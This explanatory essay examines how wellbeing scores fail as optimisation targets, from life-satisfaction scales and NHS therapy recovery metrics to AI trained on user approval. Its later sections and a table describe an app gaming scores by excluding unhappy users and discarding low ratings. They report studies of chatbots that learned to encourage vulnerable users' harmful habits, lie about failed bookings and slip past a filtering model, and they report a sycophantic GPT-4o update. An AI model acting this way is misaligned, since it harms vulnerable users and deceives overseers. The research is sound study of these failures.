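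Using the median is a good answer to the statistical objection, but the median would be a poor objective for a machine. If 51 out of 100 people are very happy and 49 are very unhappy, the median person is very happy. A system that maximised the median would rank this group above one where everyone chose the middle answer, and helping any of the 49 would not raise the median.

The other main reply is that Bond and Lang allow far too many ways of numbering the answers. A scale on which the difference between 9 and 10 is a thousand times the difference between 2 and 3 keeps the answers in the right order, but hardly anybody uses one like that. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close people's scales are to having equal steps, since a small departure may not matter in practice.

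In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) try to measure how unevenly people space the points on a response scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange the numbers on a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The numbers started at random positions so that the initial layout wouldn't influence the answers. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the steps between neighbouring numbers, divided by the largest standard deviation possible, which gives 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

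People use the scale unevenly, but usually not by much. The preferred estimate of average unevenness was 0.17, based on the 883 people who passed checks of attention and understanding. About 36% said they had wanted perfectly equal steps, and only a small minority scored above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own tallness with the heights they then reported.

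Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If the answers could be numbered in any way that kept their order, about 60% of the estimates could change direction, so that something that seemed good for happiness would seem bad for it. With only the typical amount of unevenness, about 25% could. Almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level could change direction at that amount. This largely answers the worry that the findings of happiness research might be reversed.

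But the relative sizes of the effects were much less certain. Economists use them to estimate, for example, how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and plausible unevenness could change the answer substantially. This weakness matters more to an optimiser than to most researchers. A researcher may only want to know whether unemployment is bad for people, but an optimiser also needs to know the sizes of effects to decide whether making one person very happy is worth leaving another in misery.

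Applying Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure to groups A and B shows how little unevenness this takes. The numberings 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 1.5 both have an unevenness of 0.33, about twice the average they found. Typical unevenness of 0.17 would put the middle answer at about 0.83 or 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 2. Group A would still average 1, so it would lead in one case and trail in the other. (The survey used eleven answers instead of three, so this is only an illustration.)

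Happiness scores also pass some tests that meaningless numbers would fail. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite earlier work by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, which found that people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted whether they would later quit, and that each step down the scale raised the likelihood by a roughly similar amount. In the papers Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed, reported wellbeing falls after physical violence and after people become poor. Deaton found that Americans reported better moods at weekends while their ladder scores stayed flat all week, as we would expect if the ladder measures life as a whole rather than mood.

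Correcting for how people use the scale can make their answers even more accurate. When Benjamin and colleagues applied their adjustment to people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100, the ratings agreed more closely with the heights those people reported in ordinary units. But Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues question the usual assumptions about these scales, including that the steps are equal and that different people's scores are comparable, in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (2024), which draws on long interviews about how people answer. The two lines of work are compatible because errors that differ from person to person can largely cancel out in a sample of thousands and still make any one person's score of 7 hard to interpret.

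The evidence supports using happiness scores to learn what tends to help or harm people. But it comes from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise the scores, and a fault that is small there might grow if a system were rewarded for raising them.

### Which faults could an optimiser exploit?

The effect of question order would probably be the easiest to exploit, because the app would need to control only what happens just before the question and when the question appears. If it varied both at random and repeated whatever preceded the highest scores, it might learn to talk about Ruth's cat for five minutes before asking, and to ask on Saturdays. It wouldn't need any information about why talking about the cat raises her score. Gallup ran roughly the same experiment to find the fault, but the app would keep the version with the higher score.

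The system could exploit missing answers only if it controlled whom it asks or how tiresome it is to answer. It could send fewer reminders to people who usually enter low scores, or follow every low score with a long questionnaire, which might look like concern.

The app can't easily change how much of the scale a person uses, but it can choose whom to help. If Ruth uses half the scale and Tom uses all of it, the same real improvement raises the average twice as much when Tom gets it. Software that learned which users' scores respond most would gradually shift its effort towards people like Tom. Ruth would get less help because she uses less of the scale, even though nobody's answer was false.

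The company would normally choose the number attached to each answer. If the software could change those numbers, it could raise the average without talking to anyone. Even when the numbers are fixed, they affect how the software behaves. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, a style of conversation that makes half its users very happy and half very unhappy gets a higher average (1.5) than one that leaves everybody in the middle (1), and a system that tried both would choose the first.

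Changing people's standards takes longer, because the app has to talk to the same person for months to influence what she compares her life with. It could do this by repeatedly telling Ruth that most people are lonely, or that a quiet week is a good week. Her scores would then rise even though she felt the same.

Someone checking the app might ask Ruth to rate last year as well as this one, as Prati and Senik do. But the app could influence that answer too, by convincing her that she had been in a terrible state before they started talking. She would then rate last year lower, and the corrected figures would show a large improvement. The app would find it much harder to influence her answers to calibration questions about circles, but those questions measure how she uses sliders in general, not what she expects from life.

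The company could take several of these controls away from the app. An outside organisation could ask a random sample of users a fixed question at times the app couldn't predict, and could try hard to reach people who had stopped replying. That would remove most of the advantage from timing, wording and missing answers. The app could still change Ruth's standards through its ordinary conversations with her.

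## What happens when an institution is judged by a wellbeing score?

An outside organisation could stop the app from choosing when to ask its question and whom to ask. But somebody has to hire that organisation, and the company may prefer not to, since its managers might report the average to investors every quarter and their bonuses might depend on it. Economists have considered a similar case, in which a government promises voters a happier nation and then publishes the figures.

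Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that once a government makes a national happiness index its goal, nobody can trust the index any more, even if the survey measured happiness accurately before. Respondents now have a reason to misreport their happiness, and the government has a reason to interfere with the result.

### Answering as a way of voting

As long as nothing depends on a happiness survey, people have little reason to lie in it, and random influences such as the weather cancel out across a large sample. Once the answers decide whether a government looks successful, the survey becomes an easy way to vote for or against it. A left-wing woman living under a right-wing government may report less happiness than she feels to make the government look bad, while a right-wing man may report more to make it look good. Nobody can catch them lying, because nobody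 else can observe how happy they are.

Suppose 35% of respondents support the government and add a point to their answers, 45% oppose it and take a point off, and the rest answer honestly. The average is then 0.1 too low. After a change of government, the first group takes a point off and the second adds one, so the average is 0.1 too high. The index has risen by 0.2 although nobody's life has changed. That is a third of the fall Deaton found in Americans' ladder scores during 2008. Statisticians couldn't simply subtract the error, because its size and direction depend on how many people on each side misreport and by how much.

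Frey and Gallus reason that lying in a wellbeing survey has no downside except a bad conscience, which they think hardly bothers most people. They don't cite a survey in which people lied to influence the result. People might do so even though telling the truth has no downside either and one answer among thousands barely moves a national average, just as they vote even though one vote barely affects an election.

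The incentive is stronger when funding depends on the answers. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a scheme that divides public money between regions based partly on reported happiness. Residents would then gain by understating their happiness. Stutzer knows of no incentive-compatible way to measure happiness, meaning one where answering honestly serves people best. He adds that people who feel like parts in an engineering project may rebel or stop taking the question seriously.

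App users could have similar motives. Someone fond of her companion might enter 9 every night because she has read that the company withdraws unpopular versions. Someone else might enter 2 because low scores bring longer conversations.

### What a government can do to its index

The honest way to raise the index is to improve people's lives, for instance by reducing unemployment, since being unemployed makes people much less satisfied. A second paper, *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013), covers the alternatives roughly in the order a government could use them.

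Before the survey, the institution can try to influence how people see their circumstances, especially if it controls the media. When designing the survey, it can put the happiness question before the political ones, or hold the interviews in spring or on Valentine's Day. It can also define the population to leave out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill and include visitors. During the fieldwork, it can send polite reminders to people who are probably content and leave alone those in social housing who haven't replied. Afterwards, it can discard the lowest answers as outliers, on the grounds that nobody could have meant them seriously.

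If all this fails, the government can switch to another measure, such as the share of time people spend feeling unhappy, brain scans or blood pressure, and claim that it is more scientific. Frey and Gallus also consider a government that hands out a happiness pill, which differs from the other tactics because people might really feel better. The crudest option is to delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones.

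Two of these tactics would remove depressed people from the figures. Leaving out the mentally ill would raise the average, just as it rose when unhappy users stopped answering the app. Excluding outliers could do the same without any mention of illness, because the answers furthest below the rest come from the people it is most important for the survey to find.

Governments have manipulated economic statistics by choosing convenient definitions, leaving groups out and falsifying figures. Several have left the long-term unemployed out of the unemployment rate, and Stutzer cites research on how British governments influenced that rate once it became politically important. Frey and Gallus report that Argentina gave its inflation as 9.7% when the true rate was apparently close to 24%. In 2010 the European Commission found that Greece had deliberately misreported its deficit and debt figures.

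These are predictions in the case of happiness. Deaton showed that question order affects answers, but Gallup caused that effect by accident. Frey and Gallus concede that few researchers have measured how much governments manipulate even ordinary statistics.

They expect a happiness index to be manipulated more than other official statistics, for two reasons. A single index attracts all the attention, so there is more to gain by raising it. Happiness is also harder to check, because it can't be observed directly. A journalist can compare official inflation with prices in the shops, but can't tell an invented happiness score of 8 from a real one.

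Frey and Gallus explain the temptation convincingly, but their conclusion that the index becomes worthless seems too strong. Unemployment and inflation figures are still useful in many countries, although governments have manipulated them, and voters don't yet choose governments mainly by a happiness index. Frey and Gallus's own remedies also suggest that much depends on who compiles the figures. They recommend free media, competing parties, a body as independent as a central bank to construct the index, and several indicators at once, because several are harder to fake than one. Stutzer would use happiness surveys as one source of information among several, not as a performance indicator.

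### A score with the wrong weights

A government that never cheated could still go wrong. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post on the economist Kimball's blog, argues that an index will fail as a target if it gives the wrong weights to the things people care about. The argument comes from a passage that Kimball and three other economists cut from their 2019 response to a proposal by Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard to make wellbeing the goal of government. Kimball later published the passage in the post.

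Suppose Ruth cares equally about enjoying her evenings and thinking well of herself, but her nightly score gives enjoyment three times as much weight. While nobody is trying to raise the score, her enjoyment and self-regard usually rise and fall together, so the score is a decent guide. Then the app finds a style of conversation, perhaps one that gets her laughing at her own failures, that raises her enjoyment by 2 and lowers her self-regard by 3. Her score changes by 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, but by her own weights the change is 2 − 3 = −1. Ruth is worse off even though her score rose, she answered honestly and nobody tampered with the survey.

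Kimball argues that if life satisfaction gives too little weight to the future, to foreigners or to income, a government that maximises it may spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support. Because its budget is limited, the government will in effect look for whatever raises the score most relative to everything else people value. He concludes that an index is a safe target only if it can never rise while overall wellbeing falls.

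*Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that wellbeing scores give the wrong weights to the things people value. In one study, people considered choices such as one between a job with more pay and a job that allowed more sleep. They were more likely to choose the higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. Another study surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools, shortly after they had ranked the hospital posts they wanted. The researchers estimated how much of one feature, such as prestige, the students would give up for another, first from their real rankings and then from how happy or satisfied they expected each post to make them. The two sets of estimates typically differed by 60% or more.

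Benjamin and colleagues define wellbeing as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed, clear-headed and unbiased. Medical students making a careful decision about their careers probably come fairly close to meeting those conditions. A hedonist, who defines wellbeing differently, could still say the students were mistaken to chase prestige that wouldn't make them happy. The economists avoid treating choices as a guide in extreme cases such as addiction and suicide, and severe depression is presumably another such case.

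They suggest replacing the single question with many, covering matters such as health, anxiety and a sense of purpose. Further questions would find out how each person would trade one aspect of life against another, and those answers would supply the weights:

index = sum of (weight of each aspect × its level).

This index roughly tracks what the person prefers when changes are small, but an optimiser may make large changes. A lonely man gives company a high weight, but after a year of talking to an app for six hours a day he may want no more of it, and a system that still uses his old weights will keep supplying it. The method would also use Ruth's own weights, and if she thinks she doesn't deserve to be comfortable, she may say she would give up a lot of comfort for almost nothing.

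### When a 9 counts as recovery

Health services already work to wellbeing targets of a kind. NHS Talking Therapies, formerly called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, treats adults in England for depression and anxiety disorders. It saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23. Patients fill in questionnaires at every session, normally the PHQ-9 for depression and the seven-question GAD-7 for anxiety. For some disorders, such as social anxiety, a more specific scale replaces the GAD-7.

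The rules are in NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), in a version updated in March 2024. A patient counts as a clinical case if she scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. She has recovered if she was a case at the start of treatment and is below both thresholds at the end. The recovery rate leaves out anyone who wasn't a case to begin with:

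recovery rate = 100 × recovered ÷ (finished treatment − not cases at the start).

A man whose anxiety score stays below 8 throughout counts as recovered if he starts at 10 on the PHQ-9 and finishes at 9, perhaps because he was tired on slightly fewer days. Another man whose anxiety score also stays below 8 does not count as recovered if he starts at 24, near the top of the scale, and finishes at 12, even though his score has halved and he may be able to get up and see his children again.

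A patient can also score 9, which is below the threshold, while feeling like a failure nearly every day (3 points) and having low mood, poor sleep and tiredness on more than half the days (2 points each). Even a patient who has thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day could score 9, though a therapist is supposed to notice and act on that answer whatever the total.

NHS England deals with part of this by requiring a minimum change. A patient shows reliable improvement if her score falls by at least 6 on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, and the other score doesn't reliably worsen. Smaller changes could easily be ordinary fluctuation in how people answer. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement. The man who went from 10 to 9 therefore doesn't count as reliably recovered, while the man who went from 24 to 12 counts as reliably improved.

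The rule requires a large enough fall in only one of the two scores. Someone whose depression score goes from 10 to 9 while her anxiety score goes from 11 to 7 counts as reliably recovered because her anxiety has improved, even though her depression has hardly changed.

Requiring a minimum change also doesn't show which symptoms have improved. When the app got Ruth to bed earlier, her score fell from 12 to 7. If her anxiety score was low and steady, the service would count her as recovered, but not reliably recovered, because her score fell by only 5 points. One more good week of sleep could lower it to 6, and she would then count as reliably recovered even though she still scored 3 for feeling like a failure.

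The two definitions give different national recovery rates. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026), 50,884 referrals finished a course of treatment that month, of which 2,136 had not been cases at the start. Of the other 48,748 referrals, 24,704 recovered (50.7%) and 23,425 reliably recovered (48.1%). So 1,279 of the recoveries, about one in twenty, involved no reliable improvement.

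The opposite problem is larger. In the same month, 34,905 referrals showed reliable improvement, 11,480 more than showed reliable recovery. Even if those 11,480 include all 2,136 patients who started below the thresholds, at least 9,344 people improved substantially but were still cases at the end, so helping them did nothing for the service's recovery rate.

### Discharged on a good day

Since April 2024 the national standards have used reliable recovery and reliable improvement. The May 2026 statistics give the targets as 50% for recovery and 68% for improvement. For 2026/27, NHS Providers lists 51% and 69%, and 805,000 courses of treatment, up from 700,000. The manual sets 53% and 71% for 2028/29. Services therefore have to treat more people and achieve reliable recovery and improvement in a larger share of them.

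The cutoff makes some patients more attractive than others. On the PHQ-9 alone, a patient who starts between 10 and 15 must drop 6 points to count as reliably recovered. One who starts at 20 must drop 11 points, and one who starts at 24 must drop 15. A manager who cared only about the recovery rate would look for patients who start at 15 or below.

NHS England tells services in its manual that the standards are not a goal in themselves, and it lists practices that may improve the figures without helping patients. Services can concentrate on people with milder problems, or discharge patients as soon as they reach the recovery threshold, before they have learned enough to stay well. They can also give someone only an assessment and a single workshop, which counts as a course of treatment because the definition requires at least two clinical sessions.

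Early discharge can make treatment look more effective than it is, because questionnaire scores go up and down. Suppose a patient isn't getting better, but her scores fall below the thresholds in one session out of five by chance. If treatment ends after a fixed number of sessions, she has a 20% chance of finishing below them. If the therapist can stop at the first good score, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, within ten sessions, assuming each session's score is independent of the others. Requiring a minimum change in score makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, especially if the patient filled in the first questionnaire in an unusually bad week.

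None of this shows how often services do these things, though a manual probably wouldn't warn against practices that nobody had tried or thought of trying. Therapists made a more direct accusation to PoliticsHome, a political news site. They said NHS England's figures were misleading because they included hundreds of thousands of people who had dropped out without any follow-up, and that this helped the service meet its targets for waiting lists and recovery. In 2021/22, 1.24 million people entered treatment and 688,000 finished a course.

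More recent figures show the same kind of gap. NHS England (2026) reports that 160,175 referrals ended in June 2026 for any reason, while 58,029 finished a course of treatment. The 26,698 people who reliably recovered were 48.1% of those who started as cases and finished a course, but only about 17% of all referrals that ended. The lower figure would measure the therapy unfairly, since some people need only an assessment and advice, and others need help that the service doesn't provide. But a person who has just been referred can't tell from the higher figure how likely she is to recover.

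The service has a fairly strong defence. Before it began measuring symptoms at every session, many therapy services had no final score for a large number of patients. Those patients tended to have done worse, so the services overestimated their results. The service now has outcome data for 98.5% of people who have a course of treatment, and it counts the few without a final score as not recovered, so losing track of unhappy patients doesn't improve its results.

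Patients treated mainly for depression started with an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2 in 2022/23. That is well above the range a manager trying to game the score would choose, although an average can't rule out selection at particular services. The programme also publishes the outcomes of every service, according to NHS England's *Service standards*, so outsiders can look for suspicious differences.

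The change of target in 2024 also counts in the service's favour. Frey and Gallus expect institutions under pressure to move to an index that is easier to do well on, but the service moved to a stricter one. Its result for May 2026 would have met the old standard of 50% recovery. It missed the current target for reliable recovery by about two percentage points, which would be surprising if gaming were easy and universal.

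The manual also tells therapists not to assume that a falling score means recovery. A patient with post-traumatic stress disorder may report fewer intrusive memories because she is recovering, or because she has become better at avoiding reminders of the trauma. People with severe social anxiety can score below the threshold on the general anxiety scale because they have stopped going anywhere that frightens them. Therapists are supposed to look at individual answers and at a separate measure of how far the problem interferes with work, home and friendships, and to continue treatment if the problem still interferes. Ruth's refusals of invitations might show up there, even though her PHQ-9 total looks fine.

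### Is Tom depressed?

Besides moving thresholds, an institution can change the definition of the illness. Suppose that three weeks after his father's death, Tom has low mood, poor sleep, little appetite, no energy and trouble concentrating nearly every day. These are enough symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression under the American Psychiatric Association's criteria.

A doctor using the fourth edition of the association's manual, the DSM-IV, would probably not have made the diagnosis. The criteria excluded symptoms that bereavement explained better. The exclusion lasted two months and didn't apply if the mourner was suicidal, psychotic, severely impaired, markedly slowed down or morbidly preoccupied with worthlessness. The fifth edition, the DSM-5, removed the exclusion in 2013, so a doctor can now diagnose someone like Tom after two weeks.

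Supporters of the change pointed out that the exclusion applied only to bereavement. A man with the same symptoms after a divorce or the loss of his job got the diagnosis, and studies suggested that depression after a death was much like depression after other losses. They also worried that doctors would attribute serious depression to grief and fail to treat it. The two-month limit also seemed to imply that normal grief should be over by then, which is false.

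Critics replied that two weeks after a death is far too early to tell grief from illness. They feared that doctors would prescribe drugs to people who needed only time and company. One critic, Jerome Wakefield, argued that people whose symptoms fell under the exclusion were not especially likely to become depressed again later, which suggests that most of them had never had the disorder. He agreed that singling out bereavement was inconsistent, but he wanted to extend the exclusion to other losses rather than remove it.

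Both sides had a point, and the DSM-5 partly accommodates the critics with a note that calls for clinical judgement after a loss and explains how grief differs from depression. According to the note, grieving people usually keep their self-esteem, while worthlessness and self-loathing are common in depression. The old exclusion had also broadly treated a preoccupation with worthlessness as a sign of depression. So the change matters to Tom, but the old exclusion would not have applied to a mourner who thought about herself as Ruth does.

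Tom feels the same under either edition. If an app reported how many of its users were depressed, the number could rise when the app adopted the new criteria, and the app could reduce it by bringing the exclusion back. It would be reclassifying Tom by changing the definition of depression, without having to change anything about him, even what he expects from life.

The psychiatrists who argued about this weren't trying to improve a score, so an auditor can't treat every change of definition as cheating. A more practical safeguard is to report results under both the old and new definitions for a while, much as NHS England publishes recovery alongside reliable recovery. Readers can then see how much of a change in the results comes from the patients and how much from the new definition.

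### What software could do with the same controls

The economists, psychiatrists and health officials in these disputes were concerned with people and institutions, so the last column of the table is inference. It assumes that an AI system controls the questions, the sample or the thresholds, and that its training or instructions favour a higher score.

| Tactic | Evidence from institutions | What an AI could do (inference) |
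|---|---|---|
| Shape perceptions before asking | Predicted for happiness indexes | Tell users how much better they are doing than most people, then ask for a rating |
| Choose a favourable question | A pollster's accident shows that question order matters; deliberate use is a prediction | Keep whichever wording scores highest, including one that never touches on self-regard |
| Leave out unhappy groups | Documented for unemployment figures; predicted for happiness | Move depressed users to a "support" version of the app whose scores don't enter the average |
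| Pursue only happy non-respondents | Predicted for happiness indexes | Send reminders only to users who are likely to enter a high score |
| Drop low outliers | Predicted for happiness indexes | Classify ratings of 0 and 1 as accidental taps |
| Switch to a kinder index | Predicted for happiness; the English therapy service moved to a stricter one | Recommend to managers whichever of twenty measures has improved most |
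| Choose patients near the threshold, or stop once they cross it | The English service warns against both; nobody has shown how common they are | Give most attention to users just short of the line, and stop helping Ruth after one good night |
| Redefine the condition | Psychiatrists changed a definition openly, for medical reasons | Relabel daily remarks about worthlessness as a personality trait |

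A government that wanted to do these things would need statisticians to carry out its instructions, and one of them might talk to a newspaper. Software could arrive at the same practices by trial and error, without anyone ordering them or even noticing them. But a company can keep a complete record of which ratings its software discarded and which users it moved, which could give an inspector more evidence than most governments would provide.

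The simplest precaution is to let the system see the thresholds but not set them, and to count every missing answer as a failure, as the therapy service does. A company could also refuse to count anyone as recovered while any single answer remained at "nearly every day". Ruth's total of 6 would then no longer pass, because she answered 3 for feeling like a failure. But she would pass as soon as she changed that answer to "more than half the days", and the app could influence it because it talks to her every evening.

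## Do AI systems trained on people's approval go wrong in this way?

Most of the claims about AI in the table were inferences. We can test some of them because companies already train language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on whether people like their replies. Researchers have also trained models this way to see what goes wrong.

### From a thumbs-up to a different reply

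OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company that makes ChatGPT trains its models. (Sycophancy is an AI's unjustified agreement with, or praise of, its user.) OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, and trains it to imitate good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a message, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

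People can't score every reply, so developers often train a second model to predict their preferences. They show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. The second model learns to give each reply a number, r, so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Reply A to Ruth's message about forgetting her sister's birthday tells her that she has had an exhausting week and is too hard on herself. Reply B suggests ringing her sister. If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that about 73% of raters would prefer A. Training will then push the chatbot towards replies like A, even if nobody at the company has decided that comforting Ruth matters more than encouraging her to ring her sister.

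A rater usually judges a reply soon after reading it, so the rating mostly reflects how the reply felt to read. It might take weeks to find out whether ringing her sister would have helped Ruth. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. The effects that matter arrive late and are hard to observe across many users, so companies train on the ratings they can collect at once. They think training on immediate ratings works well when people can judge success immediately, as with computer code that either runs or doesn't. In Ruth's case, a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of mood than of wellbeing.

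It also matters who gives the rating. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will grade it, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model can use what they reveal about themselves to learn that different replies please different people.

### Rewarding a chatbot for bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this kind of rating to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Using real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so language models simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the simulated user was to give each one. For example, a reply that was equally likely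 to get an 8 or a 10 scored 9.

After each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and retrained the model on both groups. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

In the therapy-style setting, a simulated user described a problem and the chatbot replied once. The problems covered twelve topics, including drinking, gambling, anger and social isolation. The users strongly wanted to continue the behaviour and rated replies higher when they supported it. In three other settings, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time, or answered political questions.

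Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all settings, but it gave some bad replies to people considering something harmful. Within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in the other settings too, and it became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever, compared the theft to a temporary loan and told her how to avoid anyone noticing. In the booking setting, the model claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained larger models, although even the largest was small, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

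So far, every simulated user rewarded bad advice. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would presumably give a better rating to a chatbot that told them a useful but unwelcome truth. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice. A vulnerable minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage these users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate replies.

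In an app with a thousand users, 2% is twenty people. An inspector who read twenty conversations with randomly chosen users would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of theirs.

The model could also learn to target vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In a further experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another version, both groups sent the same opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Ruth's nightly remarks about being worthless would be a much plainer cue than a favourite colour, and the app wouldn't need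 to identify them as a sign of illness.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model still gave harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem in the first place. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

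They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations before each round of training and remove any it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting it produced a subtler problem. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to remove these conversations, even though the researchers had told it that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

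When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They had used an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and such text may not reflect how a model actually produces its reply, so we shouldn't treat it as reliable evidence of motive. But the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a happiness maximiser by reading its reasoning, because that reasoning would express concern for Ruth's wellbeing.

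This experiment is strong evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence about how often it operates. All the ratings came from simulated users, which the researchers wrote to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. The researchers argue that a small minority is enough, which their 2% result supports. They also cite a separate study in which a model trained on real people's judgments of its answers learned to mislead them, though the stakes were lower. None of the twelve therapy topics in the experiment was depression. Newer and more capable models might be better at resisting this kind of training, or better at spotting whom to exploit, and an experiment on small models can't show which.

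### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fed their anger, encouraged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

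The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company doesn't say how much weight each signal had, but invented figures show how a change in the weights could favour flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If approval makes up 40% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

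Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users. Those results came from ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore relied partly on people's approval both to train the model and to test it.

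By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later promised to block releases over problems like this even when user trials look good.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. The explanation is still some evidence, because OpenAI had better data than anyone else and little reason to blame a signal it wanted to use. The quick correction is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery affected a great many people. A model that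 had learned to behave badly only with people like Ruth might have stayed in use for much longer.

### Being told that you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. The researchers first gave 11 models more than 11,000 descriptions of personal situations. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other members had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average.

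Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved.

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their own behaviour. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts and found larger increases in how far people felt in the right, of 62% and 43%. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less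 but did not protect them from its influence.

Tom could easily have been one of these participants. If a chatbot told him that anybody would have snapped at his father and that he had nothing to make up for, he would probably feel better and rate it highly, but he might also be less likely to ring his mother.

The evidence for dependence is thinner than the paper's title suggests, because it consists of people's trust in the chatbot and their stated intention to return. The researchers did not follow anyone to see whether they came back. They also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving one making people doubt themselves. (They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.)

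The agreeable chatbot left people thinking better of themselves, which might help Ruth. But it endorsed their behaviour, and in her case that would mean telling her she was right to turn down invitations and promotions.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

The participants in those experiments were not patients. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, studied language models acting as therapists. They first reviewed ten documents used to guide and train therapists in the United States and Britain. According to these, a therapist should offer hope and avoid stigma, but should also challenge a client's thinking when appropriate. A chatbot that has learned to agree with people will be bad at challenging their thinking.

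Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models after giving them this guidance as instructions. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. They also responded inappropriately to some serious symptoms, and sometimes encouraged delusions, which the researchers think is probably due to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The tests of the models' replies concentrated on suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations and mania, so they covered emergencies more than ordinary, persistent depression.

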